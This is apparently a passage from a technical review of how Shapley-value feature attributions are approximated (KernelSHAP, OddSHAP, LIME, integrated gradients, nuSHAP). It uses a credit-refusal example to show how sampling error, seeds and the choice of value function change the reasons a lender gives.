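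With this change, a number of runs roughly proportional to d log d is guaranteed to give a good fit, although the attributions are less accurate where interactions are strong. On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP software's KernelSHAP on average. On one dataset of community records, with ten runs per input, the mean squared error divided by the squared size of the exact attributions was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the SHAP software's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Even at 0.014, the estimates were off by about 12% of the overall size of the attributions.

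Pairing mattered more than the new probabilities, cutting Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more in every setting of the experiment that varied the sample size. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In the formula for any input's Shapley value, a set S and its complement Sᶜ have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so only the difference between their outputs, v(S) − v(Sᶜ), matters. A regression on unpaired sets also has to fit the part that the two outputs have in common, and errors in that fit distort the attributions.

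Their method, OddSHAP, appeared in February 2026 and fits only the part that matters.

1. It draws subsets in pairs, runs the model on them and takes half the difference within each pair.
2. It fits a tree ensemble to the sampled outputs and uses it to find the strongest interactions among three, five or any other odd number of inputs. It describes these with functions that are 1 or −1, depending on whether S contains an even or odd number of the inputs involved. Such a function changes sign when S is replaced by its complement, as half the difference does.
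3. It fits a regression with one term for each input and one for each chosen interaction, and computes the exact Shapley values of the fitted function.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight problems, with about 100 runs per input, and OddSHAP had the best average rank. With 10,000 runs, its error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the seven problems in their main comparison. The gain depends on having enough runs to detect the interactions. With fewer than ten runs per input, OddSHAP instead returns the attributions of the tree ensemble from the second step, which may not add up to the model's own total. OddSHAP's own computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs.

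When the program fits the regression, a constraint keeps the total of the attributions exact. The dummy, symmetry and linearity axioms hold only in the limit. For linearity, this is because the choice of interactions depends on the outputs observed so far.

Most methods so far decide how to choose subsets before seeing any output, although the adaptive programs for permutation sampling use earlier outputs to decide how many runs each input gets. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier outputs to choose which subsets to run next. It fits a statistical model that predicts the output for every subset, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and then runs the pair of subsets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It is 233 to 1,634 times faster than an earlier program of this kind, which took up to 23 hours for 2,048 runs, and has similar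 accuracy.

Across 14 problems with 14 to 111 inputs, ShapleyOG had a lower pooled error than OddSHAP at every budget from 256 to 8,192 model runs, and needed as few as half the runs for the same accuracy. OddSHAP still reaches a given accuracy sooner when a run takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is faster when a run takes a tenth of a second or more. KernelSHAP is now a dated choice for a slow model with a reasonable budget.

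### Training a network to output the attributions

All these estimators repeat their computation for each applicant. An amortized explainer does most of the computation in advance. *FastSHAP* (Jethani et al., 2021) trains a second network that takes a case as input and outputs all the attributions in a single pass.

Training uses KernelSHAP's regression but averages the error over many cases. At each step, the program picks a case x and a subset S of its inputs, runs the original model to get v(S), and sums the network's attributions for S. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between that sum and v(S) − v(∅). This doesn't require exact attributions for any training case. If the network minimized this error perfectly, it would output exact Shapley values, but in practice its outputs are approximate and differ between training runs.

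Fast approximations don't automatically satisfy any of the Shapley axioms. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes two ways to handle the gap between the sum of the attributions and the correct total. Splitting the gap equally among the inputs makes the sum exact, while adding a penalty during training only brings it closer. Neither method ensures that an unused input gets zero or that inputs that contribute equally get equal values.

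Fast approximations are useful when time is short. A payment company, for example, may have only milliseconds to explain a suspicious transaction. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, trained amortized explainers for eight versions of the Shapley value on fraud, credit and other risk data, and compared them with KernelSHAP run on a large sample. Even in the version with the best agreement, which used a reference of all zeros, the two methods named different top inputs about 10% of the time. That much disagreement may be acceptable for sorting a queue of transactions, but it is hard to defend in a notice that gives someone the main reason for a refusal.

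### LIME's local fit

LIME, which dates from 2016 and is older than KernelSHAP, also fits a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one, but it is meant to describe the complicated model's behaviour near one case. The program creates altered copies of the application, runs the model on them, and gives less weight to copies that are further from the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, often after limiting the number of inputs, and reports the coefficients.

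LIME's coefficients depend on how fast the weights fall. Suppose LIME uses the same hybrid applications as before, and each input switched back to the reference cuts a hybrid's weight to a quarter. With all 16 hybrids, the coefficients are 3.2 for history, 3.2 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. They add up to 11.9 instead of 9.5, and delinquency drops from first place to third. The coefficients for history and utilization are 2 each if the weights do not fall at all, and approach 4 each if the weights fall very steeply.

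Four is also how much the log-odds would fall if the applicant corrected the utilization entry alone. A very local fit can therefore be better than the Shapley value for estimating the effect of that correction. But the same software can give 2, 3.2 or 4, depending on a setting the applicant never sees.

KernelSHAP has the same general form as LIME, but it uses different weights and adds a constraint on the total, which LIME lacks. KernelSHAP's kernel gives a set with one of the applicant's values as much weight as a set with all but one, so it does not measure closeness. LIME gives unused inputs zero and equal inputs equal coefficients only in the limit of many samples, and only for suitable weights. It satisfies linearity if it reuses the same samples and does not select inputs.

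### Gradient methods

Neural networks allow a faster method than using hybrid applications. The software that trains a network can compute the slope of the output with respect to every input in one backward pass. The simplest attribution method, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the input's value.

A slope describes only what happens close to the applicant's values. Suppose h and u measure how far the history and the utilization have moved from the reference (0) to the applicant's values (1), and their joint effect grows smoothly as 4hu. At the applicant's values both slopes are 4, so the four attributions are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which total 13.5 instead of 9.5. Where the output is flat, the attributions are too small instead. If the lender is explaining a 99.9% probability of default, all the slopes are close to zero, even if these inputs raised the probability from 50%.

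Integrated gradients, also from 2017, addresses both problems by averaging the slopes on the way from the reference x′ to the applicant x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The path is a straight line, and α is the fraction of it covered so far. For the history, the slope at α is 4α, which averages 2 over the path. The Shapley value is also 2. The attributions add up to the whole gap because the slopes along the path, each multiplied by its input's total change, account for every change in the output between the two ends. This property is called completeness and is the same condition as efficiency.

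The program replaces the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 points, according to Sarpong and Commey. With five points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, history and utilization get 2.4 each, so their total is 4.8 instead of 4. With fifty evenly spaced points, the total is 4.08. The completeness check compares the total with the actual gap between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, and if the two differ too much, the user adds points. The check needs only two extra runs of the model, but it can miss errors that cancel out between inputs.

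A result can pass the check and still differ from the Shapley value. Suppose the joint effect is 4h²u instead of 4hu. The outputs for all the hybrid applications stay the same, so the Shapley values are still 2 and 2. Integrated gradients gives the history 8/3 and the utilization 4/3, because it also depends on the model's behavior between the reference and the applicant. It therefore violates Shapley's symmetry axiom. It does satisfy a weaker version, in which two inputs with equal values get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the model's output. An unused input gets exactly zero however many points are used, since its slope is zero everywhere, and linearity also holds.

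Integrated gradients averages a model's slopes, so it works only when those slopes show how the output changes with each feature. It doesn't work on tree ensembles, because their output is a series of flat steps with zero slope almost everywhere.

Several related methods fix one weakness but have another. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the case, which makes the scores more stable, but they still don't sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the reference. DeepLIFT's scores do sum to that difference, and it computes them in one backward pass through the network's layers. However, they match integrated gradients only under restrictive conditions, which networks with attention layers do not meet. Integrated gradients is still the most widely used method that averages along a path, but gradient approximations that need less compute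 are common for studying the internals of language models.

### Surviving axioms and convergence

In the table, "yes" means that the axiom holds in every run, and "in the limit" means that it holds only as the number of samples or points grows. A run is one evaluation of v(S).

| Method | Correct total | Zero for an unused input | Symmetry | Linearity | Typical cost per case | Converges to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
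| Permutation sampling | yes | yes | on average | yes, with the same orders | d − 1 runs per order | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | yes | in the limit | in the limit | yes, with the same subsets | 10d runs or more | Shapley value |
| OddSHAP | yes, above 10d runs | in the limit | in the limit | in the limit | about 100d runs, plus fitting | Shapley value |
| Amortized explainer | only if corrected | no | no | no | one pass, after training | fixed once training ends |
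| LIME | no | in the limit at best | in the limit at best | only without selecting inputs | hundreds or thousands of runs | its own local fit |
| Integrated gradients | in the limit | yes | weaker version only | yes | 20–300 gradients | the path integral |
| Gradient × input | no | yes | weaker version only | yes | one gradient | no further steps |

The last column matters most for a decision that someone may contest. If a lender doubts a result from permutation sampling or KernelSHAP, it can improve the accuracy with more runs. With LIME, more samples would bring the history's coefficient closer to 3.2, not to 2. Repeated runs would agree more closely as the samples grew, and the lender could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the results are right.

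Some methods that look like Shapley estimators fit a tree ensemble or another convenient function to the model's sampled outputs and report the exact Shapley values of that function. If the function cannot reproduce the model, some error remains however many times the model is run. To correct this, a method can estimate the contribution of the differences between the function and the model and add it to the result. In the comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues, this correction reduced the error of a tree-based method on all eight problems, by factors between about 1.4 and 12.

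## How approximation error changes the reasons given

A lender that explains a refusal ranks the attributions and names only the largest few in its notice to the applicant, so an estimation error may leave the notice unchanged or replace one of the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues consider a notice that gives two reasons. The refused applicant's exact attributions are 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries and 2 each for history and utilization, so the notice should name delinquency and inquiries. If the estimate for history is 0.4 too high, the notice stays the same, but if it is 0.6 too high, history replaces inquiries.

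### Error relative to the gap

The gap at the cut-off is the difference between the smallest attribution in the notice and the largest one left out. For this applicant it is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. An error too small to change the list when the gap is 2 can easily change it when the gap is 0.1.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explanation method 50 times on each of 50 cases and measured how much the estimates for neighbouring inputs overlapped. If the estimates are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the overlap depends only on the gap between their means divided by that standard deviation. *Shapley in Context* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model's risk assessments of three companies, where the ranks hardly moved when the average attributions were far apart and fluctuated when they were close.

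How often permutation sampling gets the applicant's list wrong depends on the number of orders sampled. Only the values for history and utilization vary from order to order. Whichever comes later gets 4, and the other gets 0. Either one therefore overtakes inquiries if it comes later in more than 62.5% of the orders. With ten orders, that means seven or more, which has a probability of 2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 34%. In 11% of ten-order runs, even the first reason is wrong, because an input that comes later in eight of the orders averages 3.2. With 100 orders, the list is wrong in about 1.2% of runs, and the first reason is almost never wrong.

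A low average error across all inputs does not guarantee a correct list of reasons. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) found in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that the estimators with the most accurate values overall were not necessarily the best at identifying the few largest values. One reason is that the list depends on differences between estimates. Overestimating both inquiries and history by 0.6 leaves the notice unchanged, but underestimating one by 0.3 and overestimating the other by 0.3 changes it.

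### How many orders are enough

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give a number of orders that is sufficient whatever the distribution of the contributions. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. For an estimate φ̂ of a Shapley value φ, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2mε²/r²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

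m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here m is the number of orders, each drawn independently at random, and r is the range of the input's marginal contributions (largest minus smallest). ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Halving ε quadruples the number of orders needed, while cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% raises it by less than half.

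For the applicant's history, the contributions run from 0 to 4, so r = 4. With a tolerance of 0.25 (half the gap) and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives 16 × ln(200)/0.125, or 679 orders. The same orders are enough for utilization, because its error is always equal and opposite to the history's. Enumerating all the subsets gives the exact values in 16 model runs.

The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible distribution. With 679 orders, the actual chance of an error above 0.25 is about 0.1%, and the chance of a wrong list is less than one in a billion. Other formulas give very different numbers of orders for the same applicant and a 1% failure rate:

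| Method | What the lender must know | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | the gap and the variances | 107 |
| Hoeffding, one input | the range of its contributions | 679 |
| Hoeffding, all four inputs at once | the largest range of any input | 856 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | the variance | 6,400 |
| Hoeffding, all four inputs at once | only the range of the model's scores | about 19,300 |

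*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* gives the versions for all inputs at once, which replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2d/δ) for d inputs. It also notes that the range of the contributions is usually unknown in practice. If the lender knows only that the scores v(S) span 9.5, a contribution could lie anywhere from −9.5 to 9.5, so the lender has to use r = 19.

The normal approximation gives the smallest sample size, which is about right for this applicant. Maleki and colleagues object that the approximation becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit, and that nobody can calculate its error for a finite sample without knowing the distribution. It can mislead when a feature rarely contributes. In the lender's yes-or-no decision, delinquency triggers the refusal in one order out of twelve, and a random sample of ten orders has a 42% chance of missing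 all such orders. The program then reports an attribution of 0 with an estimated standard error of 0, which makes the wrong attribution look certain.

### When reversed orders remove the error

Running each order backwards as well as forwards removes the error in the attributions for the applicant's log-odds, because no effect on the log-odds involves more than two inputs. One order and its reverse take eight model runs, including the reference and the full application, which is half as many as enumeration takes.

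The yes-or-no decision has larger interactions, so one pair is not enough. Of the 12 pairs formed by the 24 orders, eight give ½ each to history and utilization, the correct top two. The other four give ½ to delinquency or inquiries in place of history or utilization, so a lender that relied on one random pair would name a wrong reason a third of the time. A second random pair would not be a reliable check, because two pairs give identical attributions 47% of the time even though no single pair gives the exact values.

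Mayer and Wüthrich give a numerical example with five inputs, three of which interact. One pair of orders gives exact values for the two inputs that don't interact. For the other three, it gives −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, while the exact values are −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. The input with the exact value 0.60 ranks fourth by size in the exact results but second in the estimate. More pairs would reduce the error, but the lender would again need a way to decide how many are enough.

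### Repeated runs on real data

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often the leading inputs change when a lender or hospital reruns the software. Their four datasets were German Credit (988 loan applicants), Give Me Some Credit (GMSC, 45,000 borrowers), census records for predicting income, and medical records for predicting diabetes. They trained a decision tree, two kinds of tree ensemble and two kinds of neural network on each dataset. Keeping each model fixed, they explained every test case five times with KernelSHAP, drawing a new sample of 100 reference cases each time.

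Five runs make ten pairs of explanations per case. Hwang and colleagues compared each pair in several ways, including the distance between the two sets of attributions (the square root of the summed squared differences), the overlap between the two top-three lists, and the agreement between the full rankings, with more weight on the top. They also recorded how often the leading input differed. For the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables of data, the results were:

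| Dataset | Pairs with different leading inputs, random reference cases | The same, improved sampler |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| GMSC | 42.9% | 32.0% |

The improved sampler, Compress Then Explain, picks reference cases whose distribution closely matches that of the full training data. It helped on GMSC but not on the two smaller datasets. On GMSC, the five runs did not all produce the same leading input in 68% of cases with random sampling and 62% with the improved sampler.

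Hwang and colleagues compared the distances between attributions with a threshold based on random ways of dividing a total attribution of 0.4, and almost none exceeded it. For ten inputs, their formula puts the threshold at about 0.125 on the probability scale. If attributions of 0.020 and 0.018 trade places, the main reason changes, but the distance between the two explanations is less than 0.003. A developer who monitors only this distance would conclude that the explanations are stable.

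### Where the variation came from

GMSC has ten inputs, which form 1,024 subsets, and Hwang and colleagues let KernelSHAP use up to 1,024, enough to cover them all. Each run therefore gave essentially exact values for its own 100 reference cases. The leading input changed because the reference cases changed, so a better method of sampling subsets would not have helped. Increasing the reference sample from 100 to 1,600 cases reduced the share of pairs with different top-three lists from 49% to 19%.

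German Credit has 16 inputs, which form 65,536 subsets, and KernelSHAP again used at most 1,024 of them. Even when every run used all 790 training cases as the reference, the top three inputs differed in 9–13% of pairs of runs for the neural networks under most samplers. Since the reference was the same each time, this disagreement must come from the choice of subsets.

The difference between these two sources may also explain why other researchers have found SHAP more stable. In two of Conti and colleagues' four datasets, SHAP gave the same values in all 50 runs, to the precision of the computer. That would hardly be possible if each run had drawn new reference cases. In the other two, neighbouring inputs overlapped somewhat, mostly among the less important ones.

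K-Means sampling also gave very similar results from run to run, but they were far from the results for the full reference. It sorts the training cases into clusters, which come out nearly the same each time, and replaces each cluster with one typical profile. This causes error because a model's output for a typical profile is not the average of its outputs for the customers in the cluster. For example, if a model adds 4 to the log-odds when utilization is above 70%, two customers at 20% and 80% have an average penalty of 2, while a profile at 50% has none. For the decision tree on GMSC, the top three under K-Means differed from the top three under the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random sampling. Running K-Means again would not reveal this error, because every run produces nearly the same error.

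Explanations also varied between runs for some confident predictions. They generally varied more for predicted probabilities between 40% and 60% than for those below 10% or above 90%, but on GMSC several models showed the reverse. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for confident predictions can be small and close together. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk, yet no two of the five runs gave the same top three inputs. The amount of credit ranked from first to sixth, and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. This applicant was an extreme case. The median applicant in that dataset had three inputs that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

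These figures do not measure how often refusal notices would give the wrong reasons. Only 6.7% of GMSC borrowers had become seriously delinquent, so a lender would presumably have approved most of the test cases. The rankings also use the absolute size of each attribution, so the top input can be one that lowered the applicant's risk, which could not be a reason for refusal. When KernelSHAP uses only some of the subsets, as on German Credit, its seed setting does not control all of its random choices, so the experiment cannot generally separate the effect of the reference cases from that of the subsets. The comparisons with the full training data have a further problem for neural networks, because the model's reconstructed outputs differed between the two sets of runs, by up to 0.216 in probability on GMSC. This does not affect the decision tree's 89%.

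Retraining the model also changes the explanations, and on the smaller datasets it generally changed them more than drawing new reference cases did. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit was the most important input overall in 96 models and second in the other four, but one repayment variable took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. An exact method would show the same spread if the models really use the variable differently.

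### A test for a list of reasons

An approximation selects the correct list of reasons if its certified error is less than half the gap between the smallest exact value that belongs on the list and the largest that does not. Call these values a and b, and let ε be the certified limit on the error of every estimate. Each input that belongs on the list has an estimate of at least a − ε, and every other input has an estimate of at most b + ε. If ε is less than (a − b)/2, then a − ε is greater than b + ε, so the estimates select the correct list. If the notice also puts its reasons in order, ε must also be less than half of each gap between neighbouring reasons on the list.

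The lender does not know the exact gap, but it can test the estimated one. If the estimated gap is more than 2ε, the exact values must fall on the same sides of the cut-off as the estimates. This test is harder to pass than one on the exact gap, because estimation error can shrink the gap. With 679 orders and a certified error of 0.25, the applicant's list is almost certainly right, but the lender cannot confirm it this way because the estimated gap can never exceed 0.5. To be sure of passing, the lender needs an error below a quarter of the exact gap, which takes about 2,700 orders.

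Sampling this much makes no sense for four inputs, since 16 model runs give the exact attributions. With thirty inputs and the same range, tolerance and failure rate, the bound for all inputs at once requires 1,114 orders, or about 32,000 model runs, compared with more than a billion for brute force. The stricter check on the estimated gap would need about four times as many runs as the bound. Sampling can therefore support a list of reasons for a model with many inputs if the gap is not too small.

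The certified error has to include the error from sampling reference cases. If the attribution is defined over the whole training set, each sampled reference case gives one draw of the attribution, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of the draws. On the probability scale, each draw lies between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For a gap of 0.01 and a failure rate of 1%, the bound requires about 424,000 reference cases for a single input. GMSC has only 36,000 training cases, so the lender would do better to use them all.

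Statistical tests can certify a list with fewer samples, at the price of stronger assumptions. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, treat the estimates as normal and test whether each leading input really ranks above those below it. Their approximate sample size for separating inputs i and j is

n = (z / (φ̂ᵢ − φ̂ⱼ))² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²),

where σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the variances of single contributions and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate or 2.58 for 1%. With the applicant's exact gap and variances, this gives the 107 in the earlier table. On 30 test cases from each of five datasets, the share of runs with a wrongly certified ranking stayed within the chosen error rate. But the tests often certified very little. On German Credit, at the 5% level, they could not confirm even the top input for more than a quarter of the cases.

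A lender cannot keep adding samples until an ordinary test passes, because each repeat of the test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this problem either by using a stricter test that stays valid however often the program repeats it, or by discarding the estimates for the two unresolved inputs and resampling them. The second method uses few samples on inputs that are clearly ranked first or clearly irrelevant, and most on those near the cut-off.

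The failure rate also applies to each applicant separately. If a lender refuses 100,000 people and certifies each list of reasons at a 1% failure rate, up to about 1,000 of them could receive a wrong list.

### Ties, seeds and repeated runs

More sampling cannot resolve a tie between two inputs. If the applicant's notice had room for three reasons, history and utilization would tie for third place with 2 each. Kolpaczki and colleagues count a list with either one as correct, since both lists have the largest possible total. But with 100 unpaired orders, history and utilization get different values in 92% of runs, and the notice lists whichever has the higher estimate. Exact computation reveals the tie, but the software may then break it by column order. A lender should state a rule for ties, such as naming both inputs, and could apply the same rule when the gap is too small to matter.

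Fixing the random seed makes the program draw the same sample every time, which lets an auditor reproduce the notice but does not make the estimate more accurate. With ten orders, about 34% of seeds give the applicant a wrong list, and a lender that has fixed one of those seeds will give the same wrong list every time. If it uses the same orders for all applicants, the error also favours the same input in every similar case. A lender could also choose a seed that produces the reasons it prefers. It would need to try about six seeds on average to find one that names the short history instead of the inquiries.

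Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting the range of each attribution and how often each input appears on the list. This is useful to a developer or auditor. With ten orders per run, five runs on the applicant all give the same list only 12% of the time, so the instability would usually be obvious. But the applicant needs one list, and averaging the runs is a better way to produce it than choosing among them. Averaging five runs of ten orders is the same as one run of 50, and reduces the chance of a wrong list from 34% to 6.5%.

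## Why an exact attribution can still mislead

With enough computing time, a lender can make the estimation error as small as it likes, but it still has to justify its definition of the attribution. It must explain how it filled in the inputs it treated as unknown and what anyone may conclude from the numbers.

### Filling in the unknown inputs

According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley attribution. The main dispute is whether to average over all the reference cases (interventional) or only over those that match the applicant on the known inputs (conditional).

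Suppose a lender has 100 reference customers. Of these, 45 have both a high balance and high utilization, 45 have neither, 5 have only a high balance, and 5 have only high utilization. The model adds 4 to the log-odds of default for high utilization and ignores the balance. The applicant has a high balance and high utilization.

| Known inputs | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
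| none | 2 | 2 |
| balance | 2 | 3.6 |
| utilization | 4 | 4 |
| both | 4 | 4 |

The 3.6 arises because 45 of the 50 customers with a high balance also have high utilization, so the balance predicts the model's output. The interventional attributions are 2 for utilization and 0 for the balance, which the model never uses. The conditional attribution of the balance is still ½ × (3.6 − 2) + ½ × (4 − 4) = 0.8, which leaves 1.2 for utilization.

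This violates a condition that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed for models, under which an input gets zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. It does not violate Shapley's dummy axiom, which is less strict, because knowing the balance changes v(S).

The interventional version has a different weakness, because it can depend on the model's output for records unlike any customer's. Suppose now that 50 of the customers have both problems and 50 have neither, and that a new model adds 4 for both and nothing for neither. No customer has only one problem, so the training data did not determine what the model adds in that case. Say it adds 6 for high utilization with a low balance and nothing for low utilization with a high balance. For a customer with both problems, the interventional v(S) is then 5 with only the utilization known and 2 with only the balance known, so the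 exact attributions are 2.5 for utilization and −0.5 for the balance.

The high balance appears to have lowered the applicant's risk only because of how the model scores records that no customer has. A dishonest developer could change the model's outputs for these impossible records, which would alter the attributions without altering any real customer's score. The conditional attributions are 1 and 1 however the model scores those records.

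### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used causal theory to argue that the interventional average is the right way to drop an input. Others objected to the impossible records it can create. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluded that the choice depends on the application. They described interventional values as true to the model, because only inputs the model uses get credit, and conditional values as true to the data, because they account for correlations among the inputs.

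"True to the Model or True to the Data?" compares interventional and conditional Shapley values on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. It trains a logistic regression to predict default, ranks each applicant's inputs by one set of values or the other, and then sets up to ten inputs to their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was almost certain, because in a linear model the interventional value of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the input is set to its average. But the experiment does show that a conditional ranking can mislead applicants by directing them to an input that has no effect on their score.

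Conditional values did better in a second experiment, where the aim was to learn about biology. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few inputs from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Changing the model can also spread the credit. An elastic net, which shares weight among correlated inputs, did so even with interventional values.

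Credit for unused inputs can also help an auditor. In a model of five-year mortality based on a US health survey, conditional values gave some importance to body mass index, which the model did not use but which correlates with inputs it did use. An auditor could use conditional values in the same way to detect that a model relies indirectly on a protected characteristic the lender left out, although ordinary correlation analysis can reveal this too. Including body mass index in the explanation also reduced the importance of the other inputs, so conditional values depend on which unused inputs the analyst includes.

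For a decision about a person, interventional values seem the better default, because a stated reason should at least be something the model used. The lender then has to check how far the attributions depend on unrealistic records. The term "interventional" can also mislead, because it refers to changing a number in the model's input. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions describe causes in the world only under further assumptions, which people rarely state. For example, a customer who pays off a balance also lowers their utilization, but the method may change one without the other.

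### An exact score of zero for the input that fixes the output

If the inputs are independent, the interventional and conditional values are the same and this dispute disappears, but exact values can still be surprising. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with a regression tree, a decision tree that outputs a number. The tree has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ is 1 and −1/2 when x₂ is 0. The case to explain is (1, 1).

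The values of the four subsets are:

- nothing known: (1 + 1 + 3/2 − 1/2) / 4 = 3/4
- only x₁ known: 1
- only x₂ known: (1 + 3/2) / 2 = 5/4
- both known: 1

The exact Shapley values follow directly:

- x₁: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 0
- x₂: ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4

Setting x₁ to 1 guarantees an output of 1, yet x₁ gets a score of 0. x₂ gets all the credit, even though it cannot change the output while x₁ is 1.

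Comparing the case with one reference at a time shows how this happens, because the interventional value is the average of the single-reference values.

| Reference (x₁, x₂) | Its output | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Relative to the reference (0, 0), x₁ raised the output, and relative to (0, 1) it lowered the output by the same amount. These effects average to zero, which hides both of them. Using a single reference does not always help, since the value of x₂ relative to (0, 0) is still twice that of x₁.

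The gap between the two scores can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace the outputs 3/2 and −1/2 with 1 + 2α and 1 − 6α, which gives scores of 0 and α. The problem also occurs when the output has no jumps. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs similar examples with smooth models and with models whose output changes at a limited rate.

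*Explainability is Not a Game* describes a hypothetical college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The prediction for an honours student is always 1. For other students, it depends on their field of study and whether they come from an urban household. For an honours science student from a city, the exact scores are 0 for honours status, 1/12 for the household and −1/2 for the field of study. An adviser who read these scores as reasons would give the field of study as the main reason, although changing it would not alter this student's prediction.

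### nuSHAP, a replacement based on logic

Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading if an irrelevant input gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets zero. They define relevance logically. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the case guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. In the tree, {x₁} is the only such set, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not.

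They don't blame Shapley's formula for the failure. They blame the value function, and propose replacing it with

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

For the tree, v is 1 for {x₁} and {x₁, x₂}, and 0 for {x₂} and the empty set. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With this value function, an input's score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. The function also works when the output is a category that can't be meaningfully averaged, such as a type of disease.

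The new scores contain less information about the size of each input's effect and none about its direction. Suppose each input for the refused applicant from earlier sections can have either the applicant's value or the reference's. For the yes-or-no decision, the logical scores are 5/12 each for history and utilization and 1/12 each for delinquency and inquiries, the same as the ordinary Shapley values for that decision. For the log-odds, the lender must first choose a tolerance, the largest change that doesn't count as a different output. If the tolerance is 0, all four inputs are necessary and each gets 1/4. If it is 2.6, history, utilization and delinquency get 1/3 each and inquiries get 0. If it is 3, the scores are the same as for the yes-or-no decision. The logical definition doesn't require the lender to choose an average, but it does require a tolerance, and the reasons can depend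 on that choice too.

These scores are rigorously defined, but nuSHAP, the software that computes them, only approximates them. It averages over randomly sampled orders of the inputs, as permutation sampling does, and no polynomial-time exact algorithm is known. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so a set of inputs counts as sufficient if no case in the sample contradicts it. If nobody else in the sample has the applicant's exact income, income alone counts as sufficient, unless the software treats similar incomes as equal.

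Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 20 images of handwritten digits and 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets. They scored agreement on the top five inputs from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top three. The average score was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, between 0.31 and 0.37 on census records, and 0 on the digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for several of the larger datasets.

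The SHAP software used its exact method for the census and iris models, so sampling in SHAP does not explain the disagreement on those models. For the digits, both tools relied on sampling. A low score shows only that the rankings differ, which is evidence against SHAP only for someone who already accepts logical relevance as the standard.

### Is logical relevance the right standard?

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they divide a difference from an average and do not test logical relevance. In the tree, the average output is 3/4 and the output for this case is 1, so they divide 1/4. The axioms require a score of zero only for an input that never changes v(S), and x₂ changes it from 3/4 to 5/4. No axiom requires a nonzero score for an input that guarantees the output.

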